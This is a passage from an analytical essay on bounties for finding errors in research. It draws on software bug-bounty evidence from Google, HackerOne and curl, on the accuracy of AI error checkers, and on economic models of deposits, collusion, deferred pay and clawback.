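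*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) works out when a sponsor should plant bugs for searchers to find. In its model, each potential searcher has a private cost of searching and joins if the expected prizes exceed it. The sponsor can divide a fixed prize budget between real bugs and planted ones, which are valuable only because they attract searchers. One planted bug is enough, because the sponsor does best to put all the prize money for planted bugs on whichever is easiest to find.

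In their two-person example, a real bug exists half the time, a searcher finds it half the time, and finding it is worth 2 to the sponsor. With a budget of 0.5, planting a bug raises the sponsor's net benefit by about a quarter, from 0.088 to 0.111. Planting a bug stops being useful once the budget reaches 16/17, because the prize for the real bug can then attract enough searchers by itself.

Gersbach and colleagues conclude that planting helps most when the sponsor puts a high value on real bugs, has a small budget, or thinks that real bugs are likely to exist. Their own example doesn't support the last condition, which would weaken the case for planting errors where real ones are rare. If the bug is certain to exist, the same formulas give a cut-off of 8/9 instead of 16/17, so planting is useful over a slightly narrower range of budgets.

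The advice to plant something easy is a bigger problem for research. In the model, anyone who puts in the effort to search has a chance at every bug, but a real checker can find the easy planted error early, collect the prize and stop. Planted errors should therefore be of the same kinds as the errors the sponsor cares about, and about as hard to find. That includes omissions, the only type that every AI reviewer in Litvak's test missed.

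Planting errors also requires checkers to trust the sponsor. If it pays less for planted errors, it could pretend that a real one was planted. Gersbach and colleagues suggest that the sponsor publish a sealed commitment before the search begins. This is a coded record that nobody can read until the sponsor opens it to prove what it planted. Landis objects that checkers may work out who makes the deliberate mistakes and check only those people. In research, nobody should publish a false result to keep checkers alert. A journal could instead plant errors in the copy of a manuscript it sends to a checker, provided that no other version is public, but it would have to remove them afterwards. This suits checks before publication much better than checks of old papers.

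### How finders respond to higher pay

All these calculations assume that checkers respond to money. The best evidence on this comes from Google's bounties for security flaws. In July 2024 the company raised its top reward for flaws in its most sensitive systems ("Tier 0") from $31,337 to $101,010 and did not change rewards for the lowest tier. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) compared the 18 months before the change with the six months starting in July 2024. They estimated elasticities, meaning the percentage change in bugs found divided by the percentage change in average pay per bug.

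| | Bugs per month, before and after | Average pay per bug, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 → 48.3 | $1,507 → $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 → 15.3 | $2,292 → $7,558 | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| Exceptionally good reports | 1.5 → 4.7 | $5,064 → $13,017 | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |

For Tier 0 bugs the estimate is 7.24, with a wide interval of 2.2 to 32.4 because these bugs had been very rare. The figures imply that Google went from receiving about one report every three months to more than three a month.

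So higher pay brought in few extra bugs overall, but far more of the kind Google wanted most. Multiplying the number of bugs by average pay suggests that Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, an increase of roughly $11,500 for each additional bug. That is expensive for an ordinary bug, but probably cheap for a Tier 0 one.

The causal evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A test for a sudden jump in July 2024 found one in Tier 0 bugs but not in the total. When the team left out flaws in Google's cloud products, which got their own programme in October, the total no longer rose, but Tier 0 bugs and exceptional reports still did. Average pay is also an unreliable measure because it depends on which bugs people find. It rose by 76% in two other Google programmes, even though they hadn't raised their rewards.

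After Google raised its bounties, the number of new bug hunters per month barely changed. Veterans found more of the valuable bugs, and a small group of newcomers were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues think that some hunters are professionals who seek out higher rewards, while the majority find flaws by chance and report them for whatever Google pays. Research has hardly any professional error-hunters yet. A larger bounty might redirect the few capable people towards more important papers, but training more of them would take longer than six months. The study doesn't measure whether Google's programmers took more care once their mistakes became more expensive, so it covers only one side of the inspection game.

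### Racing for one prize

Many bounties, including Knuth's and Arslan's, pay only the first person to report an error. This stops a sponsor from paying twice for the same information, but it makes each checker's chance of being paid depend on how many others are looking. Suppose several people check the same output, each with an independent 80% chance of finding an error, and each finder is equally likely to be first.

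| Checkers | Chance that someone finds an existing error | Break-even bounty at a 20% error rate | Break-even bounty at a 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 3,750 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 96% | 6,250 | 25,000 |
| 3 | 99.2% | about 9,070 | about 36,290 |
| 5 | 99.97% | about 15,000 | about 60,000 |

With a bounty of 5,000, two people checking the same paper can't both expect to cover their costs, even if every producer is careless. Each may decide not to check it for fear that the other has already started, and if neither does, the paper goes unchecked.

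Mamageishvili and Felten find the same pattern in their game. A single checker looks 99.9% of the time, while each of twelve looks only about 44% of the time. The chance that at least one of the twelve looks is the same as with a single checker, but false claims are several times more common. They recommend having as few checkers as possible, with some spares in case one is unavailable.

Opening the bounty to a huge crowd doesn't solve the problem either. In another example from Gersbach and colleagues, a search costs at least 1, the prize budget is 5, and the real bug again has a 50% chance of existing. If it exists, each person who looks has a 50% chance of finding it. Their formulas imply that fewer than one person searches on average, however many are eligible, and that an existing bug has only a 37% chance of being found. Using part of the budget to reward finding a planted bug can raise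 this to 60%, the best level for a sponsor who values finding the real bug at 10.

Checkers in real programmes sometimes duplicate each other's work. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) examined 14 years of security reports on Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, and found that about 18% of reports in a typical year repeated an earlier one. This is only a rough guide to wasted effort, because the reports include those from Google's own staff and the count omits anyone who found a flaw but didn't report it after seeing that somebody else already had.

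A race also rewards speed. The safest plan is to skim many new papers for easy mistakes and report them at once, because a checker who spends a week on one difficult analysis may find that someone else has already reported the error. Older papers also get less attention, since checkers will assume that others have already found the easy mistakes.

A sponsor can avoid the race by assigning each paper to one checker, as ERROR does, but that checker will miss some errors. In the running example, the first check of careless work costs 3,750 for each error it finds. A second independent check raises the chance of finding an error from 80% to 96% and costs 18,750 for each additional error found. If producers are careful, the second check costs 75,000 for each additional error, so the sponsor should keep second checks for papers where a missed error would do at least that much harm.

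## Judging reported errors when machines can write the reports

A reported error is only a claim until an adjudicator has examined it. Language models have made such reports much easier to write, but deciding which ones are right still takes time and skill.

### From report to payment

Software bounty programs have the most experience judging reported errors. On HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for companies and open-source projects, the finder of a flaw submits a report and a reviewer decides whether it is valid. If it is, the project fixes the flaw and pays the finder according to its policy. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists the main verdicts and how they affect the finder's reputation score.

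| Verdict | Meaning | Change in reputation |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | A real flaw, now fixed | +7 |
| Informative | Useful, but needs no security action | 0 |
| Not applicable | No valid problem that the reviewer can reproduce | −5 |
| Spam | No legitimate security content | −10 |

A research adjudicator has to make similar decisions. The first is whether the claim is correct and of a kind the bounty covers. The next is how severe the error is, which sets the payment. A correct report can still earn nothing if someone else sent it first, and the checker may not be able to know this if earlier reports are private. The checker may want to appeal if the adjudicator rejects the report, and the author may want to appeal if the adjudicator accepts it and a correction or clawback follows. A different adjudicator should hear the appeal.

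It can be harder to judge how serious a reported error is than whether it is real. Daniel Stenberg, founder of the free data-transfer program curl, wrote in his weekly email of 18 April 2026 that he had confirmed a security flaw and then decided it was "just a bug". Researchers face the same problem with mistakes that are real but may not matter. On Arslan's price list, the judgement of severity can change the payment by €350.

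Adjudicators also disagree with each other. Zheng and colleagues searched 9,942 public HackerOne reports for pairs with nearly identical text but different verdicts, and found 259. In one pair, two people gave almost the same demonstration of the same weakness, which lets an attacker trick users into clicking on something they can't see. Palo Alto Software accepted the report it received and fixed the flaw, but Kubernetes, an open-source project, marked the other report as informative because the flaw exposed no sensitive action. Both decisions may be right, since a flaw can matter on one website and not on another. The 259 pairs also don't show how often verdicts are inconsistent, because the team left out pairs with the same verdict.

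In 155 of the pairs (60%), the finder with the higher reputation got the better verdict, and in 66 (25%) the finder with the lower reputation did. The rest were ties. Zheng and colleagues suspect that reviewers are more lenient towards finders they trust. This is plausible, but the reputation scores come from finders' public profiles and rise after a successful report, so the better verdicts may partly explain the higher scores. Still, it would be easy to hide the checker's name from the adjudicator.

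### Who pays for a false report

Most bounties pay only for valid reports. This protects the prize money but not the adjudicator's time, as Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, show with a simple model. A finder spends time t looking for flaws and time v making sure that the suspected flaws are real. The finder's payoff is

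**b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v),**

where D(t) is the number of suspected flaws found, Φ is the share of them that are real, b is the bounty for each valid report and W is the value of the finder's time. Validation time v appears only as a cost. If the finder submits everything, every real flaw still earns its bounty, and someone else has to weed out the rest. The best amount of time to spend on validation is therefore zero.

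Many finders seem to have behaved this way. Between January 2013 and June 2015, 34.5% of submissions to the public programmes of Bugcrowd, another platform, were invalid. At HackerOne, 54% were invalid before the company acted.

Suppose a sponsor pays a bounty of 5,000 for a correct report and spends 200 judging each report. A checker has a suspicion with a 20% chance of being right and could find out for 100 whether it is. Submitting it immediately is worth 1,000 on average. Checking first would reduce the expected gain to 900, so the checker submits it and leaves the work to the adjudicator.

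A deposit can make checking first the better choice. If the checker must put down 200 and loses it when the report is invalid, submitting immediately is worth 0.2 × 5,000 − 0.8 × 200 = 840. Checking first is still worth 900, because the checker submits only if the suspicion is right. The checker now validates first whenever validation costs less than 160. Some false reports will still arrive, since submitting an unverified suspicion pays if it has more than a 3.8% chance of being right (200 ÷ 5,200), but the people who send them now cover the cost of judging them.

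The deposit has to suit the bounty. With a bounty of 10 and a deposit of 200, a checker would need to be at least 95% sure of a report before submitting it. Deposits work even worse when the adjudicator is unreliable, because honest checkers lose money on good reports. Checkers who submit correct duplicates should also get their deposits back.

Laszka and colleagues examine a deduction for each invalid report rather than a deposit, but the two have the same effect if the finder can pay the deduction. They compare it with two limits that HackerOne introduced, one on the accuracy of finders' past reports and one on the number of reports each finder can send in a given period. The table shows the largest improvement in the sponsor's net benefit that each policy achieves in their numerical example.

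| Policy | All finders equally good at validation | Some finders much worse at it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum accuracy | 70% | 31% |
| Cap on reports | 55% | 13% |
| Deduction for invalid reports | 69% | 52% |

These figures depend on assumed costs and abilities, but the reasons for the ranking are convincing. A loose cap achieves little, and a tight one also keeps out valid reports. An accuracy requirement forces people who are bad at validation to spend a lot of time on it or leave. A deduction lets each finder decide how much validation is worthwhile. All three can drive finders away if the bounty is too small.

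HackerOne reported that its two limits together reduced invalid submissions to about 25%. I expect caps to work less well now unless the sponsor verifies identities, because someone with an AI system can easily write reports under many names. An accuracy requirement has a similar weakness if a person with a bad record can open a new account. If newcomers must first prove themselves, the programme loses some good reports from people who have only one to make.

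Fees for submitting reports are rare. Stuart Schechter, an earlier writer on paid software testing, proposed charging finders the cost of processing their reports, but Laszka and colleagues say nobody does this because it would deter too many people. Stenberg has resisted calls for an entry fee at curl. He expects trouble with international payments and refunds, and thinks a fee would deter some people who have found real flaws.

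Adjudicators have other complaints besides false reports. In *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports*, Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) asked 90 maintainers of open-source software to rate the benefits and difficulties of handling these reports. The biggest difficulties were finders who cared mainly about money or public credit, and pressure to review reports. Maintainers most wanted help from security experts and more information about finders' reputations. Most authors and journal editors would probably need similar help, because judging errors isn't their main job either.

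### Planting errors for a friend to find

An author could also cheat a bounty by putting a mistake in a paper, telling a friend where it is and sharing the reward. A commenter raised this possibility under *The ERROR project*, Andrew Gelman's blog post about ERROR, and two of ERROR's organisers replied. Authors can't nominate their own papers or choose the checker, so the author would have to plant an error, wait years for other researchers to cite the paper and hope that ERROR picked both the paper and the friend. Malte Elson called this a bad trade for a few thousand francs.

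He is surely right about ERROR, but the protection comes from its rules, not its payments. The checker's top bonus is ten times the bonus an author loses over a major error. The commenter replied that he was thinking of very recent papers in the news, or of bounties on work before publication. An open bounty on new papers, with no limits on who can report, would be much easier to cheat.

Collusion is profitable when the bounty exceeds what the author loses. In the running example, planting an error earns the pair a bounty of 5,000 but costs them a clawback of 10,000, so they lose 5,000. When producers take care, errors become rare, and the sponsor needs to raise the bounty to 15,000 to keep checkers looking. The higher bounty may encourage people to plant errors, because the pair would then gain 5,000 from doing so.

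If the clawback is larger than the bounty, authors and checkers are tempted to hide errors rather than plant them. For example, a checker who finds a genuine error might earn 5,000 by reporting it, while the author would lose 10,000. A secret payment of 7,500 from the author to the checker leaves both better off, and the error stays in the paper. If only money matters, making the clawback equal to the bounty removes both temptations. Concern for reputation makes planting errors less attractive but gives authors another reason to buy silence. The sponsor can make such deals riskier by sending a random sample of papers that passed their first check to a second checker.

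### What happened to curl's bounty

curl is a small open-source project with an enormous number of users. Stenberg estimates that it has about thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its bounty began in April 2019 on HackerOne, and a separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, paid the rewards. By January 2026 the project had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or roughly $1,150 each, as Stenberg recounts in a series of posts that includes *The pressure* (2026).

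The share of submissions that turned out to be real vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Stenberg mostly blamed AI-written reports, which were often plausible and took a long time to disprove. He also thought human reporters had become worse and were exaggerating minor problems. But an article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties* says he knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections.

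The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to make them up. It also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws on GitHub, which hosts its code. Submissions dropped substantially. But GitHub lacked features the team wanted, such as a way to publish invalid reports, and on 1 March curl returned to HackerOne, still without a bounty.

From then on the reports were much better. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that poor AI reports were no longer a problem, even though almost every report now used AI to some degree. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities returned to about 15 or 16%, while the number of reports doubled again. When asked what the project had done differently, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, said that only the tools had changed.

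This makes it hard to say what ending the bounty achieved. The fall in February may have been due to the loss of the reward, the move to GitHub, or both. The later improvement probably had more to do with better AI. Money doesn't fully explain the flood of 2025. Other open-source projects also paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, and HackerOne's figures for them were mostly flat or slightly down over the same period. Stenberg still suspects the reward was a big part of the reason for the flood.

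The good reports have created a different problem, which is the work of reviewing them. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate in 2024. If 15% are real, the project gets about one vulnerability a week, plus six reports that somebody has to read carefully and reject. Stenberg's email of 11 April 2026 explains that many of the rejected reports describe unclear documentation or genuine bugs that aren't security problems. These take longer to reject than nonsensical reports.

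Real vulnerabilities take even more work. Stenberg has to assess how serious each one is, write a fix, trace when the flaw entered the code and explain it to the public. In May he was spending almost all his days on security reports and thought he might soon have to cut his hours. In an email of 12 June 2026, he counted 18 confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting announcement. According to a later post, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the 14 October release would fix 22, and the team had brought it forward because one of them was rather significant.

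Stenberg wants companies that use curl to pay for more developers, who could share the work of judging reports and fixing bugs. The project doesn't need money for finders now, because reports arrive for free and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has itself started scanning the code through a service described in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. I think a research sponsor should likewise secure money for adjudicators before it advertises a bounty, and expect to need more of them if the bounty works.

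### How accurate AI checkers have become

Results from early 2025 explain why AI-written reports had a poor reputation. One benchmark contained 83 published papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a published correction or a retraction. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. Some of the other flags may have been real mistakes that weren't on the list. Eight runs of the same model rarely found the same errors, so rerunning it didn't help confirm a finding.

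By the end of that year, Bianchi and colleagues had confirmed 83% of the flags they checked by hand from their GPT-5 system, which had also found 60% of the errors planted in their own papers. The papers and types of error were different, so the gap doesn't measure how much models improved. But a checker whose flags are usually right is a much more practical source of reports than one whose flags are nearly always wrong.

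Mathematics suits AI checkers particularly well, because a counterexample can prove that a theorem is false as stated. Over a few months, Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own research areas (*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, 2026). It flagged a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five. Some were counterexamples to stated theorems. In his own 2023 paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a faulty step in a proof, which his co-author had noticed months earlier. The theorem still seems to be true.

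Five correct flags out of five are encouraging, but they are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 48%. Castillo-Ramirez also doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. More usefully, he observes that if someone shows him that a lemma fails for n = 2, he can verify it in minutes, whereas confirming every proof in a paper could take weeks. A bounty could therefore require each report to include something the adjudicator can test quickly, such as a counterexample or a short piece of code that reproduces the error.

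A larger study by MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics, used the same approach. Tim Gehrunger, who co-authored the study, describes it in *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post on the mathematics blog Proofs and Prompts. The team asked OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to extract the main theorems from papers on arXiv, a public server for papers that haven't been peer reviewed, and to search for counterexamples. The team then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity, though Gehrunger doesn't explain in the post how they verified them.

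| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge case: the intended meaning is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The number of papers with major errors fell from 39 to two, and two out of 137 is compatible with an underlying rate between 0.2% and 5.2%. The rise in the share of papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much harder to attribute to chance.

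Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and corrected what it found, which fits what his colleagues tell him. He also mentions a less welcome explanation, that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written and a model may have trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments. By then, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged using AI. The mix of subjects may also have changed.

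Even if the first explanation is correct, the falling rate exaggerates the improvement. When an author and an outside checker use the same model, the author removes the errors the model can find, and the checker then looks for the rest with a tool that has already missed them. If the model always finds the same 60% of errors, the author can remove those, but the checker will find none of the remaining 40%. In practice, models vary from run to run, so the checker would find some. A sponsor should still use a different model from the one authors are likely to use, or have people do part of the checking.

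### Checks that cost 10 instead of 600

The break-even bounty from the previous section is the cost of a check divided by the chance that it finds an error. If AI reduces the cost from 600 to 10 and the checker still finds 80% of serious errors, the bounty can be 60 times smaller.

| | Check costs 600 | Check costs 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All producers careless, 20% error rate | 3,750 | 62.50 |
| All producers careful, 5% error rate | 15,000 | 250 |

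A bounty of 300 is now enough to keep checkers looking even when every producer is careful. This avoids the cycle in which checkers leave as producers improve. It also makes planting errors unprofitable for any author who would lose more than 300. But cheap checks don't help if they miss too much. At a find rate of 60%, being careful still doesn't pay producers in the running example, however many outputs AI checks.

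These bounties cover the cost of checking but not of judging. Finding one serious error in careful work takes 25 checks on average, which cost 250 in total. If the adjudicator spends 200 on each report, the cost of judging per valid report depends heavily on what share of reports are valid.

| Share of reports that are valid | Reports to judge per confirmed error | Cost of judging them |
|---|---|---|
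| 5%, the most curl received in 2025 | 20 | 4,000 |
| 6.1%, o3 on the 2025 benchmark | 16 | 3,280 |
| 15%, curl in spring 2026 | 7 | 1,330 |
| 83%, Bianchi and colleagues | 1.2 | 240 |

Even in the worst case, each error found costs less than the 15,000 it costs with human checks. Without deposits, though, the checker pays 250 of the total and the sponsor pays the rest. Large bounties are also more dangerous when reports are cheap to produce. If a report costs 10 and the bounty is 5,000, submitting any report with more than a 0.2% chance of acceptance is profitable on average.

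Better research also makes the adjudicator's job harder. If all producers are careless, 83% of a checker's flags might be right. If all producers then become careful, real errors might fall by three quarters, while false alarms would probably stay about the same. Even though the checker is no worse, only about 55% of its flags would now be right.

AI might help judge reports too, but it needs guidance. When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-5 to sort HackerOne reports into valid and invalid, it accepted 91% of the reports that humans had accepted, but also 72% of those they had rejected. At those rates, it would accept about 730 reports from a batch of 1,000 with 50 valid ones, and only 6% of the accepted reports would be valid.

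The team then gave GPT-5 similar past reports, including rejected ones with the reasons for rejection. This test covered only reports about leaked information. GPT-5 now accepted just 14% of invalid reports and still accepted 89% of valid ones. At those rates, it would accept about 180 reports from the same batch and reject about five of the 50 valid ones. People could review rejected reports on appeal. Newer models may do better without this help. The test treats past human verdicts as correct, so a model could also learn to repeat reviewers' mistakes.

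### An AI agent claims a bounty from 2007

The physicist Garrett Lisi put his notes on mathematical physics online with a grant from the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI). In 2007, when there were about 50 notes, he offered $100 on FQxI's website to anyone who found sign errors in them (a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse). Nobody claimed the money, and he forgot about the offer.

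In September 2026 an AI agent emailed Lisi on behalf of a person called Arkadiy, reporting six sign errors. Lisi wondered whether to disqualify the agent because it wasn't a person, or because the errors had entered the notes many years after the contest, but he paid. He tells the story in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker* ("clanker" is slang for a robot).

This was a good joke for $100, but both questions would be awkward with more money at stake. A bounty needs a closing date and should state which version of the work it covers. For reports that an AI agent submits, it should also name a responsible person who can pay a deposit or lose their reputation.

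Lisi now has more than 500 notes and had been about to ask Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to look for sign errors. He thinks people can no longer compete with AI at checking mathematics. If a producer can find the same errors for a few dollars, a sponsor has little reason to pay outsiders much for them. The sponsor could require the producer to run an AI check before release and reserve bounties for errors that remain.

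### Rege's plan for machine-learning papers

Machine-learning papers often come with public code, models and test data, so outsiders can check them without first seeking permission, as ERROR has to. In *The case for a bug bounty in ML*, Amit Rege proposes an open bounty on 100 papers from 2022 to 2024, chosen mainly for their citations and use in real products. He says he finds something wrong in about a third of the machine-learning papers he reads closely enough to build on.

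| Error | Approximate bounty |
|---|---|
| Test data that leaked into a model's training data | $5,000 |
| Unreported choice of settings that reverses the main result | $10,000 |
| Central claim fails a faithful replication | $15,000 |
| Data leakage that invalidates the conclusion | $25,000 |
| Fabricated or impossibly strong baselines (the results a new method is compared with) | $50,000 |

Three senior researchers would judge each claim, with different panels for different claims. Authors would get a set period to respond, and the programme would publish everything, including unresolved disputes. Many of the checks are mechanical. For example, Rege estimates that repeating an experiment with different random starting points, to check whether the main result holds, takes about five days on one graphics processor.

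Rege puts the total cost at $3 million to $5 million, or $30,000 to $50,000 per paper. The bounties might be a small part of this. If a third of the papers each led to one award, at an average of $15,000, the awards would come to about $500,000. Judging the claims could be a bigger problem than the money. If 15% of claims were valid, 33 awards would mean 220 claims and 660 assessments by senior researchers. If only 5% were valid, as at curl, there would be 660 claims and nearly 2,000 assessments. Rege lists frivolous claims among the dangers and says that adjudication is most of the design work, but he doesn't propose a deposit or a cap. With prizes this large, I think the programme would need at least a deposit.

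Rege worries most that authors would retaliate against checkers in ways the programme couldn't prevent. He also notes that checkers would favour papers whose code and data are easy to get, which would punish authors for sharing them. Choosing the 100 papers in advance doesn't solve this, because checkers can still skip the ones without code. The sponsor could pay separately for checks of those papers and publish the names of authors who refuse to supply what a checker needs.

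## How long to hold back a reward, and how much

A producer loses nothing from a confirmed error if the sponsor has already paid the whole reward and can't get it back. In the running example, taking care costs the producer 1,000, which is worthwhile only if the probability of discovery multiplied by the loss is at least 6,667. A sponsor can reach that figure by putting more of the producer's money at stake or by allowing more time for errors to be found.

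### Bonds, deferral and clawback

A *bond* is another way to put money at stake, besides deferral and clawback. The producer deposits it before starting work and gets it back at the end of the holding period if nobody has found a serious error. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) considered bonds as a way to stop police officers and other enforcers from taking bribes. In *Corruption Lecture*, Olken presents a version of their model in which an official who takes a bribe risks losing the job and having to work for a lower wage elsewhere.

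Suppose the bribe is 1,000 and the official has a 25% chance of getting caught. A job that pays 3,000 more than the alternative is just enough to keep the official honest, because a 25% chance of losing 3,000 cancels out a 75% chance of gaining 1,000. A bond of 3,000 has the same effect without a higher wage.

| | Bond | Deferral | Clawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money the producer needs | The whole bond, before starting work | Enough to live on until the reward arrives | Enough to repay the reward, perhaps years later |
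| Who holds the money | The sponsor or a third party | The sponsor | The producer |
| Most the producer can lose | The bond, which can exceed the reward | The reward | The reward, if the producer still has it |
| Main enforcement problem | The sponsor may keep the bond unfairly | The sponsor may refuse to pay | The sponsor has to find the producer and collect |

Deferred pay resembles a bond that the producer pays in instalments, but it is weaker at the start of a career. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) treats the pay an employer has held back as a trust fund that the worker forfeits if caught shirking. The fund is empty on the first day, so a new worker has nothing to lose. In the running example, with a discovery probability of 80%, a producer needs 8,333 at stake. If a laboratory holds back 5,000 a year from a new researcher's salary, the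 fund takes 20 months to reach that level.

Akerlof and Katz show that an employer who can't demand a bond often does best to promise extra pay at the end of the career, above what the worker could earn elsewhere. They also suggest starting new workers in jobs that are easy to monitor. A laboratory could do this by checking everything newcomers produce until they have enough pay at stake.

In simple models, an employer who can demand a large bond hardly needs to monitor anyone. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (Dickens, Katz and colleagues, 1989) examines why employers nonetheless spend a lot on monitoring and rarely ask for bonds. Workers' lack of cash is only part of the reason, since most could afford at least a small bond. An employer who holds a bond also has a reason to make false accusations. Promising forfeited bonds to charity doesn't solve this, because the employer can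 still threaten to forfeit the bond unless the worker accepts lower pay. American and English courts were also unwilling to enforce penalties larger than the harm done.

Dickens and colleagues suspect that the biggest obstacle is a sense of unfairness. Penalties that seem excessive offend workers who have done nothing wrong, and managers become reluctant to impose them. A research sponsor would face the same resistance, so it should at least let an independent adjudicator decide when a producer forfeits money.

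### The best holding period

Waiting gives checkers more time but makes the reward worth less to the producer. Suppose serious errors surface at a constant rate h of 20% a year, so an existing error surfaces within T years with probability 1 − e^(−hT). After 5.5 years, this probability is two thirds, just enough to make care worthwhile for a producer who stands to lose 10,000. If the delay didn't reduce the reward's value to the producer, the sponsor could hold it for 5.5 years.

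Now suppose the producer discounts future pay at a rate r of 5% a year. A reward R that arrives after T years is worth R × e^(−rT) today, and a producer whose work contains a serious error expects to lose

**R × e^(−rT) × (1 − e^(−hT)).**

This is the deterrent value of the deferred reward. A slightly longer holding period raises it, because more errors surface in time, and this gain is proportional to h × e^(−hT). The longer wait also makes the money at risk worth less today, and this loss is proportional to r × (1 − e^(−hT)). The deterrent value is highest when the gain equals the loss, which gives

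**e^(−hT) = r/(h + r).**

With h at 20% and r at 5%, the right-hand side is 0.2, so the best holding period is about 8 years, by which time 80% of errors have surfaced. The deterrent value is then about 5,350, which is less than the 6,667 needed, so deferral alone is not enough, however long the holding period.

| Holding period | Deterrent value of 10,000 if errors surface at 20% a year | Deterrent value if a bounty doubles the rate to 40% |
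|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2,980 | 4,980 |
| 5.5 years | 5,070 | 6,750 |
| 8 years | 5,350 | 6,430 |
| 12 years | 4,990 | 5,440 |

If a bounty doubles the discovery rate, the peak comes after 5.5 years and rises to about 6,750, just enough to make care worthwhile. Any holding period from about 4.5 to 6.7 years is enough, and the producer would prefer the shortest.

The constant rate is a simplification. Venturini and colleagues' median of about two years from publication to retraction corresponds to a rate of 35% a year, which makes the best holding period about six years. But if half of all serious errors never surface, the deterrent value is halved however long the reward is held. A bounty is most valuable when it uncovers errors that would otherwise stay hidden.

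The producer's patience matters too. Someone with expensive debts might discount future pay at 15% a year. The best holding period for that producer is about 4 years, and the deterrent value is only about 3,000.

A clawback can do better, because the producer loses the money as soon as the error surfaces, whereas a deferred reward would not have arrived until the end of the period anyway. The deterrent value of a clawback is

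**R × h/(h + r) × (1 − e^(−(h + r)T)).**

At the original discovery rate, this is about 6,900 for a holding period of eight years, which makes care worthwhile. But the figure stays above 6,667 only if the sponsor recovers the money in at least 96% of cases. If the sponsor recovers it in less than about 77% of cases, deferral is the stronger deterrent. UK rules for bankers use both methods: pay is deferred for three to seven years and can be clawed back for seven to ten (*The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021).

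### Deferring more money, or paying interest on it

The sponsor could also raise the deterrent value from 5,350 to 6,667 without a bounty by deferring a larger sum, about 12,460, for eight years. A careful producer has a 96% chance of receiving the money, so it is worth about 8,000 to them today. If the sponsor can earn 3% a year on its investments, it has to set aside about 9,400. The difference of 1,400 is the cost of making an impatient producer wait. It exceeds the 1,000 that care costs and is more than twice the 600 that a check costs.

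Paying interest is a simpler solution. The deferred 10,000 fails in the example partly because it earns nothing for the producer during the wait. If the sponsor adds 3% a year, the producer's effective discount rate falls to 2%, and the deterrent value reaches 6,667 after about 7.4 years. If the sponsor adds 5%, the producer loses nothing by waiting, and 5.5 years is enough. A sponsor that defers rewards should therefore keep them in an account that earns interest for the producer.

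### When to pay as evidence arrives

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, solve a more general version of the timing problem. An employer can't see whether a worker took care, but evidence accumulates after the work is finished. The best payment date balances the value of further evidence against the cost of making the worker wait. If neither side minds risk and the worker can't lose more than the pay on offer, the employer should pay only for the best possible record and on at most two dates. Inderst and Opp's 2019 working paper of the same title names researchers as one group to whom this applies, because patents and citations take years to appear.

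In the running example, even the best possible record, with no serious errors found, is weak evidence of care. At the original discovery rate, careful work has a 97% chance of a clean record after 5.5 years, and careless work has an 87% chance. Even after every error has surfaced, the figures are 95% and 80%. Most careless producers would still collect the reward, which is why so much money has to be at stake.

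Inderst and Opp measure the strength of this evidence, I(T), by dividing the chance for a careless worker by the chance for a careful one and subtracting the result from one. I(T) is about 0.10 after 5.5 years. If the worker would accept the job on almost any terms, the employer should wait until the growth rate of I(T) has fallen to the difference between the worker's discount rate and the employer's. Only the difference matters because the employer earns a return on the money during the wait. If the worker's rate is 5% and the employer's is 3%, the wait in the example is about 12 years.

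A producer with other offers won't accept that, and the contract then has to pay sooner. Suppose the producer could earn 10,000 immediately elsewhere without taking care. The new contract must then be worth 11,000 today, to cover the cost of care as well. Two contracts that achieve this, and make care just worthwhile, are:

- 3,000 immediately and 12,460 after eight years if the record is clean, which costs the sponsor about 12,400 in today's money;
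- a single payment of about 14,150 after 4.4 years if the record is clean, which costs about 12,020.

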